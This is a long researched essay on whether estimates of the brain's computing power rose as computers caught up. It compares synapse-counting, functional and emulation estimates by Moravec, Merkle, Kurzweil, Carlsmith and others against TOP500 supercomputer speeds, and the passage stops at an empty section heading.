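# Did estimates of the brain's computing power rise as computers caught up?

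## What the estimates measure and what would count as drift

A brain compute estimate is a figure for the number of operations per second a computer would need to match the human brain in some stated respect. People have published such figures since the 1950s. Two of the best-known authors, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used theirs to forecast when machines would reach human ability. They plotted the rising speed of computers and read off the year when it would reach their figure for the brain. Critics suspect that estimates for the brain rose whenever computers got near them.

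The suspicion is hard to test without first sorting the estimates. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists published figures from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, a range of sixteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Much of that spread has little to do with when the estimates were made.

### Putting a brain and a computer in one unit

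The usual measure of a computer's arithmetic speed is the FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point number is stored as in scientific notation, as a string of digits times a power of some base, and one operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated that a $10,000 graphics chip of the time could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, and that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10^17. A computer with ample FLOP/s would still sit idle much of the time if it had too little memory or if data moved too slowly between memory and processor, and most brain compute estimates don't account for these limits.

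Older estimates often used other units, such as MIPS (millions of instructions per second), bits per second or "synaptic operations", which convert only loosely to FLOP/s. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared MIPS with FLOP/s across several decades of computers. The two rose nearly in step, but the ratio between them varied by at least a factor of 100 from machine to machine. So two estimates may agree even if one, in FLOP/s, is fifty times the other, in MIPS.

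The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron receives signals mostly through branches called dendrites and sends them down a single long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The expected size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience. Each neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. Dendrites may also process signals before the neuron fires, and some authors include extra operations for this in their estimates.

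None of this is arithmetic on floating point numbers, and nobody can simply count the brain's operations. Spikes carry most of its long-distance messages, and researchers can estimate that traffic fairly well, but, as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* points out, we do not know in detail how the brain represents the computations it performs. So every estimate depends on some rule for translating biology into operations. Three rules produce most of the published figures. (Two rarer approaches start from the brain's energy supply, which sets a ceiling, and from its communication traffic.)

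### Three ways to reach a figure

The commonest is the synapse-counting estimate:

*operations per second = number of synapses × average firing rate × operations per signal*

If a brain has 10^14 synapses, each synapse receives one spike per second, and each spike takes one operation to simulate, the estimate is 10^14 × 1 × 1 = 10^14 operations per second. In that operation, the computer adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. The estimate is proportional to each input, so a firing rate of 100 per second, which several early authors assumed, raises it to 10^16 operations per second.

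Carlsmith multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second to get 10^13 to 10^15 for this part of the brain's work. The earlier estimates of this type that he collected ranged from about 10^12 to 10^17. He traced most of the spread to different synapse counts and firing rates. Because the estimates used largely the same method, ten of them are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. If a signal at a synapse is equivalent to a thousand operations, they are all too low.

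A functional estimate starts from a piece of the brain whose job a computer can already do:

*operations per second = operations needed for the part's job × (size of the whole brain ÷ size of the part)*

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. He estimated that it makes about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second, and that a robot vision program uses about 100 instructions for each. That comes to 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he arrived at 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Kurzweil scaled up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The simulation took about 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron, which comes to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain's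 10^11 neurons.

The vision program may do less than the retina does, and the retina may be a poor sample of the rest of the brain. Carlsmith gave these estimates less weight for such reasons. It also matters for detecting drift that the estimates can change without anyone learning anything new about synapses. The figure falls if a programmer finds a way to detect edges with less computation, and it rises if a programmer discovers that the old program missed half of what the retina does.

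An emulation estimate is the cost of simulating the brain's biology at a chosen level of detail:

*operations per second = number of simulated entities × operations per entity per time-step × time-steps per second*

Here the estimate depends almost entirely on what the computer tracks. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail. At one of the coarsest, the computer tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons. That takes one operation for each of 10^13 connections, 100 times per second, or 10^15 operations per second. At one of the finest, it tracks single molecules. That takes 1,000 operations for each of 10^25 molecules, 10^15 times per second, or 10^43 operations per second. The two estimates come from the same table and describe the same brain, but differ by 28 orders of magnitude.

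Even at the level of synapses, the estimate depends on how operations are counted. In the worked example above, a synapse requires no computation until a spike arrives. A simulation that advances in millisecond steps may update every synapse at every step, whether or not anything has happened there. With 10^14 synapses, that is 10^17 updates per second, a thousand times the earlier figure for the same biology.

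### Enough to do the job, or enough to copy the brain

Someone who wants a computer to do what the brain does may need a very different machine from someone who wants to simulate the brain's biology. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate the difference with software that runs an old computer's programs on a new one. The software has to reproduce the bits in memory and how the processor changes them, but it can ignore the electrical behaviour of the components. Simulating the electronics too would take far more computing power, and the old programs would run no better. It is an open question whether the brain has a similar level, below which the details don't affect behaviour, so anyone who makes an emulation estimate has to guess.

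Even the question of how much computing power would do the brain's job has two versions, how much is enough and what the minimum is. Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and the only bridge you know is made of steel. You might work out how many bricks would do the work of that steel and conclude that 100,000 is enough. You still wouldn't know the minimum, because a cleverer design might use far fewer. And if someone asked how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge, you would have to ask in what respect.

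Carlsmith thought that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could probably match the brain's performance if somebody wrote suitable software for it, though he warned that writing it could prove very difficult. He did not say that a slower machine would fail. A later, higher estimate of what is enough therefore does not by itself show that forecasters raised the requirement. If one author writes that 10^14 is enough and a later one writes that 10^17 is enough, both can be right. They disagree only if the later author also says that 10^14 is too little. Moravec and Kurzweil did not always make clear which sense they intended, though Carlsmith finds some support in Moravec's wording for the view that he meant only task performance.

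Catalogues tend to list all these answers together. AI Impacts gives emulation figures of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 next to an estimate by the engineer Eric Drexler, who put the brain's basic functional capacity below 10^15. Most of the ten orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest figures comes from the difference between doing the brain's work and copying its parts, rather than from disagreement about the brain.

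### The charge, and three ways to explain a rise

The complaint about rising figures goes back at least to the 1990s. A review of Moravec's book *Robot*, listed in the AITopics index, says that neuroscientists "regularly adjust upward" the brain's complexity. The reviewer was almost certainly Bonnie Holte Bennett, whose review of the book appeared in the third issue of *AI Magazine* in 1999.

The complaint came nine years before Sandberg and Bostrom's large table of emulation figures, so the table cannot have prompted it. It is about neuroscientists, although forecasters are the ones usually suspected, and it concerns complexity, which is not the same as FLOP/s. A neuroscientist who finds more going on inside a neuron may be reporting a discovery. An accusation of bad faith requires evidence that somebody raised the estimate of required computing power because machines had reached the old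 figure.

Some writers have complained instead that an estimate did not rise. Dettmers (2015), a machine learning researcher writing on his blog, faulted Kurzweil for still relying on the neuroscience of 2005 when, in Dettmers's view, discoveries of the previous two years had increased the brain's estimated computing power by many orders of magnitude. He supposed that knowledge in the field doubles about every year, so that neuroscientists in 2005 knew about a tenth of one percent of what their successors knew ten years later. The doubling rate is a guess, and even if it is right, it shows only that Kurzweil's estimate was old. Whether the estimate was too low depends on what the new findings were, since they could lower it as well as raise it.

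Upward drift means a rise over the years in the central values that people publish or quote. A central value is the single figure given as the best guess within a range. Such a rise could happen in at least three ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

One is goalpost moving, in which people raise the required figure because computers have reached the old one, without new evidence about the brain. For example, an author who has long used 10^14 might switch to 10^16 two years after machines pass 10^14, having raised the allowance per signal from one operation to a hundred without citing an experiment. If this is the usual explanation, estimates should rise soon after machines pass them, the changed inputs should have no finding behind them, and hardly anyone should revise downward.

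If estimates rose because of new evidence rather than drift, each rise should follow an identifiable finding that changes a specific term in the calculation, such as a new synapse count, a new measurement of firing rates, or evidence that dendrites do more than pass signals along. The timing should not depend on progress in chips. Some revisions should also lower the estimate. Carlsmith gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s as a plausible range for what is enough to match the brain's performance, and he found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

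The remaining possibility is that people began estimating something different. Suppose that in one decade five people publish synapse-counting estimates, all at 10^14, and in the next decade five others publish emulation estimates, all at 10^18. The average order of magnitude is 14 after the first decade and 16 once all ten figures are pooled, a hundredfold rise, even though nobody has changed their mind. In a case like this, the pooled figures rise but the figures within each kind of estimate do not.

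Compilers of pooled lists also sometimes disagree about what an author estimated. In 2006 Jack Tuszynski made an estimate based on microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom list it as 10^28 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith lists it as 10^21. AI Impacts takes the top of its reported range from Sandberg and Bostrom's table. With Carlsmith's figure, the range would end at 10^25, the highest of the emulation figures, so three of the reported range's sixteen orders of magnitude depend on how one reads a single paper.

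Timing is probably the easiest of these traces to read too much into. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the computing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every 5.6 years. Because published estimates span so many orders of magnitude, machines have nearly always just passed one of them, so a new, higher estimate will often follow soon after by coincidence. Faster computers also give people an innocent reason to change the question, since few would estimate what simulating a whole brain requires before machines could simulate a sizable part of one. Emulation estimates would then appear just as computers caught up with the older figures, which in a pooled list would look exactly like goalpost moving.

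## The published figures in order of date, set against the fastest computers

Any test for goalpost moving needs two lists of dates, one for computers and one for estimates.

### When computers passed each level

The TOP500 ranking comes out every June and November. It orders supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations. The fastest computer in the ranking first passed each power of ten from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP/s in these years:

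| Level (FLOP/s) | Year | Computer | Linpack speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2002 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 3.6 × 10^13 |
| 10^14 | 2005 | Blue Gene/L, United States | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| 10^15 | 2008 | Roadrunner, United States | 1.0 × 10^15 |
| 10^16 | 2011 | K computer, Japan | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 10^17 | 2018 | Summit, United States | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 10^18 | 2022 | Frontier, United States | 1.1 × 10^18 |

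The fastest computers took twenty years to go from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP/s, or four years for each factor of ten. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had calculated 3.9 years per factor of ten for supercomputers. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, came first in the latest ranking, in November 2026, at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, ahead of El Capitan in the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported that five machines were running above 10^18 FLOP/s in June, when LineShine entered the ranking.

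These dates depend on the benchmark. Linpack suits supercomputers well, and LineShine reaches about 80 percent of its theoretical peak on it. HPCG depends much more on how quickly a machine can move data. LineShine ranked first on that benchmark too, at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of its Linpack speed, so no ranked computer has reached 10^17 on HPCG. Dettmers, who put the brain at 10^21, credited the fastest computer of July 2013 with only 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s in practical use, although it ran Linpack at 3.4 × 10^16. A writer can therefore keep computers behind the brain by using a lower figure for the computers, without changing the estimate for the brain.

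Affordable machines reached such speeds much later than supercomputers. The $10,000 chip that Carlsmith priced in 2020 ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s, a speed a supercomputer had first reached fifteen years earlier.

### Estimates before 2000

Most of the dated estimates come from the reviews in an appendix to Sandberg and Bostrom's report and in the literature section of Carlsmith's. The oldest is from 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann assumed that each nerve cell handles about 14 digital impressions a second, which for 10^10 cells makes 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second. The fastest computer of the time carried out about 75,000 instructions a second. Von Neumann counted cells, whereas most later authors counted synapses, and each cell has thousands of synapses, so his figure would be low in any decade.

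Moravec's retina estimate came thirty years later, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Both reviews give it as 10^14 operations per second, but other accounts of the book give 10^13. Sandberg and Bostrom list his publications of 1988, 1998 and 1999 in a single row, which would hide any revision between them. If the lower figure is right, Moravec raised his estimate tenfold during the 1990s.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made three estimates in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989). For one, he multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 operations per second. For another, he assumed that each of the retina's million output nerve fibres carries 100 signals a second and that each signal takes 100 additions to produce, which gives 10^10 additions per second. Because the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many cells as the retina,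 he estimated 10^12 to 10^14 per second for the whole brain.

His last method was based on energy. Sending a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, and he estimated that the brain has about 10 watts available for useful computation. That is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 of these one-millimetre steps per second. He guessed that a signal meets about one synapse per millimetre, so the limit is also about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

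Merkle concluded that the brain's raw power lay between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. His lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10,000, although he produced both in one year from the same knowledge of the brain. The gap didn't surprise him, because an addition seemed to him more powerful than a single event at a synapse. A gap that large between estimates from different decades therefore need not be due to the passage of time.

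Five more people counted synapses in the 1990s: the chip designer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Kurzweil. Their answers ran from 10^14 to 10^17. Mead multiplied 10^16 synapses by 10 pulses per second but printed the result as 10^16 instead of 10^17, an error that Carlsmith noticed. Freitas reached 10^14 bits per second, then divided by 64, the number of bits a supercomputer uses for one number, and called the result about one teraflop, or 10^12 FLOP/s. His estimate therefore differs by a factor of a hundred depending on which unit a reviewer copies.

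None of these writers can have raised their figures to stay ahead of computers, which were still far slower. When Merkle gave a figure of 10^16, the fastest computer ran at about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, five million times less. When Bostrom gave 10^17 in 1998, the fastest computer was still about 100,000 times slower than his figure.

### Estimates from 2002 to 2012

Much larger figures began to appear in 2002. The philosopher Paul Thagard, in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (Thagard, 2002), argued that hormones and proteins take part in the brain's computation and that synapse counts therefore miss most of it. His article gives 10^23 operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom list the same figure, but Carlsmith lists 10^21.

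Thagard reached his figure by treating every protein in the brain as a small processor and supposing that a neuron can influence a million others through hormones, though he admitted that he did not know how to estimate the number of neurons influenced. He also miscounted the proteins. He multiplied a billion by 100 billion and got 10^17, but the product is 10^20, so his inputs lead to 10^26. We can learn little about the brain from a figure this loose, but the article matters to the charge of goalpost moving because Thagard used it to argue, against Kurzweil and Moravec, that computers were much further from the brain than those two believed.

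Tuszynski's microtubule estimate is reported as either 10^28 or 10^21, probably because the two figures treat switching speed differently. Sandberg and Bostrom give his microtubules a storage capacity of 8 × 10^19 bits. If each bit can flip once a nanosecond, the microtubules can make 8 × 10^28 flips per second, in line with the 10^28 they list. The 10^21 figure would fit a count of states multiplied by a small speed factor or none.

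Kurzweil gave two figures in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises them as 10^16 calculations per second, enough to do the work of every brain region, and 10^19, needed to emulate the brain at a thousand calculations for each signal at a synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom published their table of emulation levels in 2008, and brain-simulation researchers at IBM and in Switzerland gave figures of around 10^18.

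The older kind of estimate continued alongside these. In 2005 the computer scientist Alan Dix got 10^16 by counting synapses. In 2010 Sarpeshkar raised his own figure from about 2 × 10^15 to at least 6 × 10^16. He used the same synapse count as in 1997 and a slightly lower firing rate. The figure rose because he allowed about 50 operations per signal, to account for learning, whether the cell fires and how a synapse's electrical effect unfolds over time. In 2012 Nuno Martins and colleagues counted 4.3 × 10^15 signals per second and assigned about 13 bits to each, for a total of 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second.

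### Estimates since 2015

Dettmers's 2015 estimate of 10^21 is among the larger figures because he included computation in dendrites. Most estimates since then have been far lower. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one firing per second, and suggested that 10^15 FLOP/s might suffice, though he warned of many poorly understood complications.

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* bases its estimate on comparing trained neural networks (an image classifier, a speech recogniser and a translation system) with the parts of the brain that do similar work. In these comparisons, a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s had 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity, so Drexler judged that such a machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. Taken literally, his ratios put the brain at 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

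The estimate depends heavily on how much of the brain one assumes each task uses. Carlsmith made a similar comparison with an image classifier, varying his assumptions about what share of the visual cortex it matched and how much larger it would need to be to see as well as people do. His estimates ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

Carlsmith based his own overall figure, from 2020, on interviews with more than 30 experts and a comparison of four methods. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough. This is the top of one of his ranges, 10^13 to 10^15, which assumes one operation per signal at a synapse, and the bottom of another, 10^15 to 10^17, which assumes a hundred per signal and would leave room for learning and for processing in dendrites. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 percent. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him probably leaned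 towards lower requirements than their field as a whole.

Authors still use quite different figures:

- *10^15 FLOP/s.* *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), on how many digital minds might be possible, takes the number straight from Carlsmith.
- *10^16 FLOP/s.* *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses this as the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17, and describes it as a deliberately rough yardstick.
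- *6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.* *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) converts an estimate of the brain's storage capacity into a speed, using 64-bit numbers and an interval of 50 milliseconds.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) treat how much detail an emulation needs as an open question, which leaves its computing requirement open too. They regard memory and the connections between processors, more than raw speed, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

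### The dated list

The table below compares 32 figures with the Linpack speed of the fastest computer at the time, except for 1958, where the speed is in instructions per second. "Synapses" marks a synapse-counting estimate and "function" marks a functional one. "Detail" marks emulation estimates and any others that add computing for molecules or dendrites.

| Year | Author | Estimate | Unit (per second) | Kind | Fastest computer |
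|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | von Neumann | 10^11 | bits | cells | 8 × 10^4 |
| 1988 | Moravec | 10^14 (or 10^13) | calculations | function | 2 × 10^9 |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10^16 | synapse operations | synapses | 2 × 10^9 |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10^12–10^14 | operations | function | 2 × 10^9 |
| 1989 | Merkle | 2 × 10^15 | synapse operations | energy | 2 × 10^9 |
| 1990 | Mead | 10^16 | operations | synapses | 4 × 10^9 |
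| 1996 | Freitas | 10^14 | bits | synapses | 4 × 10^11 |
| 1997 | Sarpeshkar | 2 × 10^15 | synapse operations | synapses | 10^12 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10^17 | operations | synapses | 10^12 |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 | instructions | function | 10^12 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | calculations | synapses | 10^12 |
| 2002 | Thagard | 10^23 | calculations | detail | 4 × 10^13 |
| 2005 | Dix | 10^16 | synapse operations | synapses | 3 × 10^14 |
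| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10^16 | calculations | function | 3 × 10^14 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10^19 | calculations | detail | 3 × 10^14 |
| 2006 | Tuszynski | 10^28 (or 10^21) | FLOP | detail | 3 × 10^14 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18–10^25 | FLOP | detail | 10^15 |
| 2009 | IBM simulation team | above 10^18 | FLOP | detail | 2 × 10^15 |
| 2010 | Sarpeshkar | 6 × 10^16 | FLOP | synapses | 3 × 10^15 |
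| 2012 | Martins and colleagues | 5.5 × 10^16 | bits | synapses | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2012 | Markram | 10^18 | FLOP | detail | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2012 | Kurzweil | 10^14 | calculations | function | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2015 | Dettmers | 10^21 | FLOP | detail | 3 × 10^16 |
| 2015 | AI Impacts | 10^16–3 × 10^17 | FLOP | communication | 3 × 10^16 |
| 2017 | Tegmark | 10^15 | FLOP | synapses | 9 × 10^16 |
| 2018 | Markram | 4 × 10^29 | FLOP | detail | 10^17 |
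| 2019 | Drexler | below 10^15 | FLOP | function | 10^17 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10^13–10^15 | signals | synapses | 4 × 10^17 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10^15 | FLOP | overall judgement | 4 × 10^17 |
| 2025 | *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6 × 10^18 | FLOP | storage | 2 × 10^18 |
| 2026 | *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | 10^15 | FLOP | borrowed | 2 × 10^18 |
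| 2026 | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | FLOP | borrowed | 2 × 10^18 |

The list omits an estimate by Malickas because its date is uncertain (Sandberg and Bostrom give 1996, Carlsmith gives 2007), and one by Seitz because it has no date. It also omits the 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second that Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, derived from the brain's 20 watts, because that figure is a physical upper limit, not a best guess. Merkle's energy figure is also an upper bound, but the list includes it because he thought it unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

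### What the medians show

The medians below compare periods, using the middle order of magnitude for any estimate given as a range, counting Drexler's "below 10^15" as 10^15, and treating every unit as one FLOP.

| Figures included | 1958–1999 | 2002–2012 | 2015–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 2 × 10^15 | 10^18 | 3 × 10^15 |
| All except "detail" | 2 × 10^15 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Synapse-counting estimates | 10^16 | 6 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 |

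The median of the full list rises about 500-fold and then falls almost all the way back. The rise comes mostly from a change in what people were estimating. Six of the eleven figures from 2002 to 2012 are "detail" figures, all at 10^18 or above, and the other five are all below 10^17. The median is the lowest of the six detail figures, so removing just a few figures can change it a lot. Without Thagard and Tuszynski, the two weakest estimates, it drops from 10^18 to 6 × 10^16.

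The synapse-counting estimates are a fairer test, because their authors were at least trying to measure roughly the same thing. Here the median rises sixfold in the middle period and then falls well below its starting point. Even the sixfold rise has little to do with how busy anyone thought the brain was. Sarpeshkar and Martins counted fewer signals per second than Merkle had, but they assigned more computation or information to each signal. Stripping that out leaves the number of signals arriving at synapses each second:

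| Author | Year | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Signals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 |
| Mead | 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 10^16 (should be 10^17) |
| Freitas | 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar | 1997 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 7.5 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Dix | 2005 | 10^14 | 100 | 10^16 |
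| Sarpeshkar | 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 10^15 |
| Martins and colleagues | 2012 | varies by region | varies by region | 4 × 10^15 |
| Tegmark | 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 10^13–10^15 |

Across the same three periods, the median number of signals fell about thirtyfold, from 10^16 to 4 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^14, while computers became hundreds of millions of times faster. Most of the fall comes from lower firing rates, as the synapse counts show no clear trend. The last median rests on only two estimates, so its exact value means little, but there is no sign of a rise.

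Functional estimates don't show a steady rise either. They were about 10^13 to 10^14 in the late 1980s. Kurzweil gave 10^16 in 2005 but 10^14 in 2012, and Drexler gave less than 10^15 in 2019. A critic could fairly point to one exception, in which Carlsmith repeated Moravec's calculation using two neural networks that predict how retinal cells respond to natural scenes. Scaled up to a whole retina, the networks need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith gave the result little weight because nobody had shown that networks so large were necessary.

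### Whether the rises followed the computers

The strongest evidence that estimates were raised to stay ahead of computers comes from 2002 to 2012. In that decade the fastest computer passed 10^13, 10^14, 10^15 and 10^16, and six estimates of 10^18 or more were published. But the timing of individual estimates fits this explanation less well. When Thagard published in 2002, the fastest computer had not yet reached Moravec's 10^14 and was more than 500 times slower than Kurzweil's figure. Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a workshop in May 2007, a year before any machine ran at 10^15. When the report appeared, the fastest computer was still a hundred times slower than Bostrom's earlier figure of 10^17, so he was not defending an estimate that computers had overtaken.

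The later figures fit even less well with the claim that estimators kept the brain ahead of computers. Computers passed 10^17 in 2018 and 10^18 in 2022, so if the claim were true, the estimates should have risen above those levels. All eleven figures published before 2000 were above the speed of the fastest computer at the time, as were ten of the eleven published from 2002 to 2012, but only four of the ten published since 2015 have been.

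The six figures below the fastest computer include nearly all the recent estimates of the computing power needed to do the brain's work. Tegmark's 10^15 was about a hundredth of the speed of the fastest computer in 2017, and supercomputers had passed it nine years earlier. Carlsmith's 10^15 was less than a four-hundredth of the speed of the fastest computer at the time. These estimates are therefore unlikely to have been chosen to keep the brain ahead of computers.

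Of the recent figures, the one from 2025 comes closest to the suspected pattern of estimates rising as computers catch up. At 6.2 × 10^18, it was between three and four times the speed of that summer's fastest machine. The timing looks suspicious, but the figure was calculated from storage, word length and a time interval, which do not depend on how fast computers are. Both figures from 2026 are lower than the 2025 one.

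### Weak points in the test

Thirty-two figures is a small sample, and six people (Moravec, Merkle, Kurzweil, Sarpeshkar, Markram and Carlsmith) account for fifteen of them. The authors also knew one another's work, and some knew each other. Merkle noted that his retina figure agreed well with Moravec's, and thanked Moravec and Drexler for comments. Merkle and Freitas attended Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop. Carlsmith interviewed Sandberg and Drexler, and based his review partly on Sandberg and Bostrom's. Excluding *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, which borrowed their figures, raises the latest median for all figures from 3 × 10^15 to 7 × 10^15, still far below the peak.

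The differences in units are a smaller problem than they look, at least for the medians. Counting Freitas's estimate as 10^12, his own conversion to FLOP/s, changes none of the medians for 1958–1999, and neither does counting Moravec's as 10^13. But a threefold or fivefold difference between periods is too small to be meaningful, because converting between bits, instructions and FLOPs could easily introduce a larger error.

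A more serious worry is that different reviewers chose the figures. Sandberg and Bostrom collected estimates for people who wanted to emulate a brain, while Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do the brain's work. The full list drops in roughly the same years as the reviewer changes, so the change may explain the drop. It can't explain the fall in the signals counted at synapses, though, because Carlsmith's review covers every synapse-counting author in the table, early and late.

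The list also mixes best guesses with deliberately cautious ones. Sandberg remarks that in 2009 he used 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s "just to be on the safe side". Without that remark, a reader could easily mistake the range for a new, higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

Each figure also appears only once, however often people repeat it. If magazine writers switched from quoting Moravec's 10^14 to quoting the brain simulators' 10^18, the figure most readers saw would rise ten-thousandfold without any new estimate.

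## Forecasters who changed their own figures

When a list pools estimates from many people, it is hard to tell whether forecasters changed their minds or the later figures came from different people. Comparing one person's earlier and later figures is a clearer test, because the question usually stays the same too. Moravec and Kurzweil are the obvious people to follow, since each gave figures over more than thirty years and tied them to dates by which computers would match people. Each would have had a motive to raise his figure if computers reached it and nothing humanlike appeared.

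### Moravec's estimate from the 1970s

Moravec's retina calculation was not his first attempt. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), he measured computing power in bits per second. He took the number of states a system could move to in one step, found its base-2 logarithm, and divided by the time the step takes. He assumed that the human nervous system has 40 billion neurons, that each is either firing or not firing, and that each can switch once a millisecond. That gives:

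*40 × 10^9 bits ÷ 10^-3 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second*

By the same measure, the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, reached at most about 10^7 bits per second. Moravec estimated that the brain was about a million times more powerful.

He got a similar answer from vision. The eye handles about ten images a second, and he supposed that the visual system applies a thousand simple operations, such as sharpening an edge, to each one. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations per second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one operation on a million-pixel image, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then lowered that factor to about 100,000, because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) repeated both calculations with the same results.

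The 4 × 10^13 is in different units from the 10^13 usually quoted from Moravec's 1988 book, so the smaller later number doesn't show that he lowered his estimate. A PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions per second, so a million PDP-10s would carry out about 10^12, or closer to 5 × 10^12 without Moravec's rounding. The 10^12 figure also matches his memory of the period. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he had compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and reached about 10^12 operations per second. Colleagues thought that horribly pessimistic, since their computers ran at 10^6.

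In 1976 Moravec expected the gap to close within ten years. A machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 then cost about $1,000 in parts. He predicted that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that a million such machines would cost a million dollars by 1986. By his later account, a workstation about as powerful as a PDP-10 still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. His price forecast was wrong by a factor of 10,000 or more, far more than he ever changed his figure for the brain.

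### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, doubted the whole approach. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976), notes dated two weeks after the essay, he wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He also saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec asked for. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

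McCarthy had a sharper objection to the vision calculation. If a PDP-10 lacked only speed, it should still be able to see, just very slowly. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each come to 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, for one picture. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer model would cut the wait to 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Someone should therefore have been able to demonstrate vision on a single image, but nobody had, which suggests that researchers also lacked the right programs. Moravec could answer that nobody can develop a program when each trial takes two days. In 1978 he complained that his own robot-vision program took several hours per run, which left him little room to experiment.

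McCarthy's view that existing computers were powerful enough makes it harder to tell whether estimates rose over time. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a 2009 post, reports that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, also kept insisting on this. It converts his view into a figure of 10^11 operations per second, the speed of a top-end PC in 2007. Treating McCarthy's 1976 remark the same way would give 10^6. The two figures would then show a 100,000-fold rise that exactly matched the growth in computer speed, even though both men held the same opinion and neither said what the minimum was.

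### The retina and the tenfold rise

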